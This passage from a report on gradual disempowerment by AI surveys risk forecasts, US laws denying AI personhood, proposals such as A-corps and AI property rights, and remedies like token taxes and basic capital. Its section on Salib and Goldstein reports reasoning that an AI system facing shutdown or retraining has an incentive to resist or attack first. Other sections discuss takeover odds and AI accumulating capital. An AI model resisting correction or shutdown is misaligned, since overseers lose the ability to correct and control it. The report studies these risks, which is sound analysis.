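Other surveys of economists are less specific. In a 2025 poll described by Karger and colleagues, the Clark Center asked leading US economists whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment within ten years. Most were unsure how large the effects would be. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a summer 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to barely change. Some thought that the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that people would lose their sense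 of purpose.

### What the public fears

Opinion polls mostly cover general unease about AI and its effect on jobs. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73 percent a year earlier.

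YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports on a May poll in which young adults were more likely than older people to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. But they were also more likely to believe that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone.

People raise worries about control when they can answer in their own words. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a pollster describes focus groups in which young Americans were concerned that AI is shifting power. Focus groups can't show how common this worry is.

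One poll question relevant to delegation appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which panel members predicted how AI would affect Americans' ability to make difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among experts, 58 percent expected that ability to improve. The public was split, with 37 percent expecting improvement and 39 percent expecting decline. Even if the ability improves, people could still have fewer important decisions to make.

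### Individual estimates

Individual researchers have given much higher figures than the typical survey answer, but for different outcomes. In the August 2025 interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud estimated a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. Duvenaud thinks this could happen even if every AI system obeys its operator. The table compares this estimate with those of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Paul Christiano.

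| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud, 2025 | 70–80% | Destruction of much of what humanity values | By 2100 |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | None |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None |
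| Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Within 30 years |

Christiano's two figures are useful because one person gave both. They show that he saw a large risk besides takeover, but that risk could include war or a human dictatorship as well as gradual disempowerment. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day. Tom Davidson compared risks without giving figures. He thinks humans are much less likely to lose power to obedient AI than to misaligned AI or a small group of people.

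People who expect AI to remain under ordinary human control seldom give a numerical estimate of the risk, so a list of published estimates overrepresents people who are worried. Tyler Cowen expects checks and balances to survive, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI as they do other technologies. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, partly because there are no comparable past events to calculate from.

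People who doubt that AI will cause human extinction can still worry about its effects on the economy. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses near-term existential risk as speculation, partly because AI had not begun to improve itself without human help, but treats job losses and concentrated computing power as urgent problems. In a survey only about extinction, this position would look like confidence that all will be well. The paper's evidence ends in 2025, before AI agents took on much of the work at companies such as Anthropic.

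### Why the answers differ

People can expect the same future and disagree about whether it involves a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes three kinds of disempowerment identified by the philosopher Adam Bales: domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they weaken people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A pensioner who lives well in an economy run by AI may be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. The paper itself argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

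Time horizons matter as much, because Duvenaud could accept the economists' forecast of higher household incomes in 2050 and still expect disaster by 2100. He thinks people might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows around them, and that the danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce and supporting people looks like a waste. He also admits that he has no decisive argument that people would fail to keep a small share of the wealth forever.

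The third source of disagreement is how easily AI can replace people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have said that demand for human labour will disappear. Economists in the Karger survey expected people to move into other work instead. In their rapid scenario, care and service jobs grow from 46 percent of the labour force to 57 percent by 2050, and unemployment is only 6 percent.

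AI researchers' forecasts of when machines could do all human work depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that all occupations could be automated by 2116, 69 years later. The gap is puzzling because an occupation is largely a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain most of it.

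*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of growth forecasts mainly to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence when most economists don't. But Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagreed widely about AI's economic effects even when they assumed the same progress in AI, and that this explained more of the disagreement about 2050 than their views on AI progress did. That result assumes the forecasters all pictured roughly the same AI, but it suggests that better AI alone would not persuade economists of Duvenaud's view, since many expect slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips to limit AI's effects.

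### Why agreement would not settle the question

Experts can all be wrong together. In 2023 AI researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in less than three years. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

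The first forecast greatly underestimated AI, and the second left little room for progress for the rest of the year. Forecasts of AI's economic effects could be wrong in either direction, because firms often adopt inventions more slowly than their makers expect. Economists also rely on the same history, in which new machines still needed people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent conclusions would be. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, which is little evidence of their accuracy for 2100.

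A survey could measure opinion on gradual disempowerment much better. Researchers could ask people to assume that AI systems obey their operators, and then estimate the chance that by 2050 or 2100 most adults could no longer support themselves without the consent of their government or an AI operator. They could ask separately whether voters could still change this and, if not, who would be in control.

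## Ownership law and proposed remedies

Whether AI systems could come to own much of the economy depends partly on law, which legislatures can still change. Today no AI system can own anything, because only a legal person can hold property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. All humans and companies are legal persons, so the status requires neither a body nor a mind, but AI systems don't have it. They are the property of the companies that create them, as Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026).

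In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots, but the idea never became law. Several US states have since ruled out AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2.

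The sponsors had different reasons for denying AI personhood. Oklahoma's wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had named robots as chief executives. Utah's law also denies personhood to land, plants and bodies of water, Fox News reports. An Ohio bill would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

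### Control without ownership

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way for software to control property without being a legal person. Someone sets up a limited liability company with an agreement that commits the company to follow an AI system's decisions, transfers assets to the company and then resigns as its only member. The company keeps the assets but has no human owner. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for about 90 days, though Bayern argued that the agreement could override this rule in some states. In a variant, two companies own each other. Other legal scholars doubt that courts would accept such arrangements, and no court is known to have done so. Laws like Tennessee's would not clearly prevent them, because the company, not the software, would be the legal person.

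A much simpler way for an AI system to control a human-owned company is for the company to do whatever the system recommends. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but they can approve every recommendation. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise companies whose members govern them through an algorithm. Software is not a legal person in Tennessee, but it can run a company, which is a legal person.

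An AI system's owner could also disappear. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects payments. If the record of its owner were lost, the newsletter would keep running, but the government would not know whom to tax. A service with no traceable owner could then undercut competitors that pay tax, which gives people a reason to hide their ownership. Fagan proposes a rule from old property law, under which the first person to gain access to an ownerless system would become its owner. The state could pay a bounty if the system wasn't worth claiming. This would return ownerless systems to human ownership, provided that someone could find them and get past the encryption.

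### Companies for AI systems to run

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry would list its human owners, who would risk only the money they had invested. Anything the company did would require a digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions to other systems, such as permission to spend up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. Under the proposal, A-corps would eventually be compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public, and businesses would have to check A-corps' certificates.

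The registry would help a victim find the responsible human. The A-corp would also own property that courts could seize. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so it would have a reason to avoid owing damages even if it did not care about the law.

The human owners would keep legal control, including the power to take the profits and close the company. But according to the paper, an owner might earn more by letting the company's AI systems use some of its assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. That would be a small step towards the dual economy, in which AI systems accumulate their own capital. Ohio's bill would block the whole arrangement because an AI manager holds a leadership position.

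### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein, who helped write the A-corp proposal, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would let highly capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages in their own right, with the aim of protecting people from a sudden takeover.

The argument starts from a conflict of interests between a company and its AI system. If the system shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. The system can't achieve its own goals if the company shuts it down or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist, which gives the company a stronger reason to act first. Threats of legal punishment do little to deter the system, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect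 it as AI became more powerful.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both therefore attack and get 1. Now suppose peace also allows trade worth 10 to each side over time. Mutual peace is then worth 13 to each side, compared with 5 for a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so in this example trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

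Contracts matter because they make small trades safe. A court could enforce a deal in which people provide an AI with computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, but it could not enforce an AI's promise not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein compare these small trades to trade between countries, which may make war between them less likely. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that the same rights would also lay the groundwork for better economic outcomes.

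The weak point is that people may have too little to sell. In the example, trade has to be worth more than 2 to the AI system, or attacking becomes the better option again. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage in some work for longer than many assume, but Kulveit's objection about cheap copies applies here too. People could also offer land, energy or computing power, but only while they still own them.

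### Would ownership speed the loss of control?

Even if trade kept peace between AI systems and people, it could gradually disempower people. AI systems that saved more than people did would own a growing share of the economy through voluntary deals, without anyone breaking a contract.

*How to Count AIs* responds to this objection to A-corps by arguing that, without them, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and the tax might do less harm than a tax on wages, because AI systems might not respond by choosing leisure over work. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, limit an A-corp's size until it had proved trustworthy, or require developers to train AI systems in different ways so that their goals varied.

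The reply is fair as a comparison with the present, since a registered company with named owners is easier to tax and close than an agent that nobody can trace. But A-corps wouldn't spread wealth by themselves, because their profits would go to whoever could afford to own them. According to the paper, badly run A-corps would also run out of money, and those that manage their resources well would remain. Such competition would favour companies that hold on to assets and delegate efficiently, which is the process that worries Critch. The case for letting AI systems themselves own property is weaker still, because any gain in safety depends on AI systems that don't yet exist, and a transfer of ownership could be hard to reverse.

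### Which steps the remedies affect

Most proposed remedies leave ownership law unchanged and instead redistribute money or restrict what AI may do. The table shows which step of the scenario each remedy mainly affects.

| Remedy | Main step | Reduces poverty? | Preserves influence? | Adopted by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI personhood | Transfer of ownership to AI systems | No | A little | Four US states |
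| Token tax | Transfer of ownership to operators | If paid out | Hardly | No known case |
| Capital tax | Transfer of ownership to operators | If paid out | Hardly | Common, at ordinary rates |
| Permits for robots and computing power | Replacement | If paid out | While the cap holds | No known case |
| Universal basic income | Transfer of ownership | Yes | Hardly | Small payments in a few places |
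| Universal basic capital | Transfer of ownership | Yes | If people control the votes | Small or partial versions |
| Decisions reserved for people | Delegation | No | If reviewers can really refuse | Some decisions in some places |

These remedies could help prevent lock-in if governments adopted them while voters still had the power to demand them, but none would reverse it once it had happened.

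### Why a tax on AI services fades

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research into a tax on these charges. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. Each government would tax AI use in its own country, so countries without AI companies could also raise money.

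The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The companies in Critch's production web, which trade mainly with each other, would therefore pay very little.

Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI services could reduce inequality at first, perhaps more than a capital tax would, because so few people own the leading AI models. In their economic model, this effect fades because AI software becomes abundant and its share of income shrinks towards zero. For example, if AI services earn 10 percent of national income, a 50 percent tax on them raises 5 percent of national income. If their share falls to 1 percent, the same tax raises only half a percent. A 50 percent tax on physical capital earning 90 percent of national income would raise 45 percent.

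A real token tax might last longer than this implies. The model separates software from the machines it runs on, but customers who buy tokens also pay for chips and electricity, so the tax would fall on some of what is treated as capital income in the model.

Other proposals also try to influence whether machines replace workers. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes charging companies more when their machines displace workers and less when the companies train staff or create new kinds of jobs. Part of the money would fund payroll tax cuts, making people cheaper to employ. The machine's owner would always pay, so no machine would need to become a legal person. However, someone would have to work out how much of each task's value came from people and how much from machines, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the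 answer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limiting the total production of robots and computing power. Companies would buy permits to build them, and the state would pay out the proceeds as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies would pay before they built anything.

### Shared income and shared capital

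Growiec and colleagues expect capital to earn nearly all income once AI can do every essential task. In the limiting case where capital earns all income, if the government taxes capital at rate t and pays the money back equally, the variance of income (a measure of how far incomes spread around the average) is proportional to (1 − t)². A 50 percent tax therefore cuts the variance to a quarter, if everything else stays the same.

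For example, suppose one person earns 100 from capital and another earns nothing. A 50 percent tax raises 50, and each person gets 25 back, so they end up with 75 and 25. The gap between them has halved, so the variance, which depends on the square of the gap, has fallen to a quarter of its original value.

A smaller wealth gap between people doesn't always mean that anyone is better off. Suppose one person has 100 units of capital and another has none. If an AI system took 50 units from the first person, the gap would halve, but the second person would still have nothing. Growiec and colleagues likewise warn that ownership by foreigners or AI systems can reduce inequality among residents, but only by making residents poorer as a group.

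Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it and whether it grows with the economy. If income per person grew by 10 percent a year after inflation, a payment that rose only with prices would lose half its value relative to average income in about seven years. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying it to capital income. They cite trials that generally found little reduction in people's willingness to work, but a trial can't show what would happen if most people had no work.

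Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of the capital itself. In the example, the second person would own a quarter of the capital and receive 25 from it directly. The incomes are the same as under the tax, but the payment grows with the capital without any decision by parliament. A tax leaves the original owners with all the capital and a reason to hide it, move it or lobby for smaller payments. In the model, both shared capital and a capital tax outlast a tax on AI services, because they draw on capital's growing share of income instead of software's shrinking one. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate shares, or ownership would concentrate again.

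Governments have adopted only modest versions of either idea. Growiec and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no country had a permanent basic income. The Marshall Islands, which may come closest, began in late 2025 to pay resident citizens about $200 every three months. Alaska's dividend is older, but it is a state programme and the amount varies from year to year. Norway's fund holds capital for the whole population but does not give individuals shares in it. The US government offers $1,000 in an investment account to each child citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The children can eventually spend the money, so the scheme lacks the safeguard that Growiec and colleagues consider essential.

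These payments could prevent absolute disempowerment, but they would do much less to prevent relative disempowerment. Someone living on a basic income can pay the rent but can't bargain by withholding work, and a government funded by AI taxes would resemble the oil states. Irwin and colleagues want such taxes in place before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. Basic capital could give people more influence if their shares carried votes, but if a public fund cast all the votes, whoever ran the fund would hold the power.

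### When capital can move abroad

A country that acts alone in taxing capital income heavily could lose much of the capital it hoped to tax. An investor who earns 10 percent before tax keeps 5 percent in a country that taxes capital income at 50 percent, but 9 percent in one that taxes it at 10 percent. AI companies can also move profits on paper by transferring their software to a subsidiary in a tax haven.

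Governments can tax land, which can't be moved abroad, and the electricity that data centres use, which is substantial and easy to measure. But natural resources currently account for less than 5 percent of income, so such taxes might raise little until that share grew. A token tax would be based on the customer's location rather than the company's, and one version of basic capital would set each company's contribution according to its sales in the country. A public fund can also buy foreign shares, as Norway's does, which would give people in a country without AI companies a claim on some of the profits from AI.

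International agreement would work better but has proved hard to sustain. Since 2024 dozens of countries have applied a minimum tax of 15 percent to the profits of large multinationals, but a deal in January 2026 exempted those based in the US from much of it. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the leading AI powers could block token taxes in the same way.

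### Decisions reserved for people

Some existing laws limit delegation to AI systems by reserving decisions for people. Under the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, people can generally refuse to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as when they have consented. In California, since 2025, only a licensed health professional may deny coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary. Delaware's requirement that corporate directors be human is broader in principle, but it doesn't require directors to form their own judgments.

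Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its permission requests, which suggests that a human signature can easily become a formality. The EU's highest court addressed part of this problem in 2023, when it held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A similar test could apply to a board that always follows its AI system, though a court would need records of how often the directors had disagreed with it and why.

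Such rules bind every firm in a country, but foreign rivals may still be faster. They also lead to more mistakes when AI is more accurate than people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* favours tool-like systems over AI agents, which would leave more decisions with people but give up some of the gains from automation. A narrower rule could reserve for people only the decisions that keep the others reversible, such as dismissing an AI manager, changing a company's purpose or shutting it down. Owners would then need to practise running the company without its AI manager.
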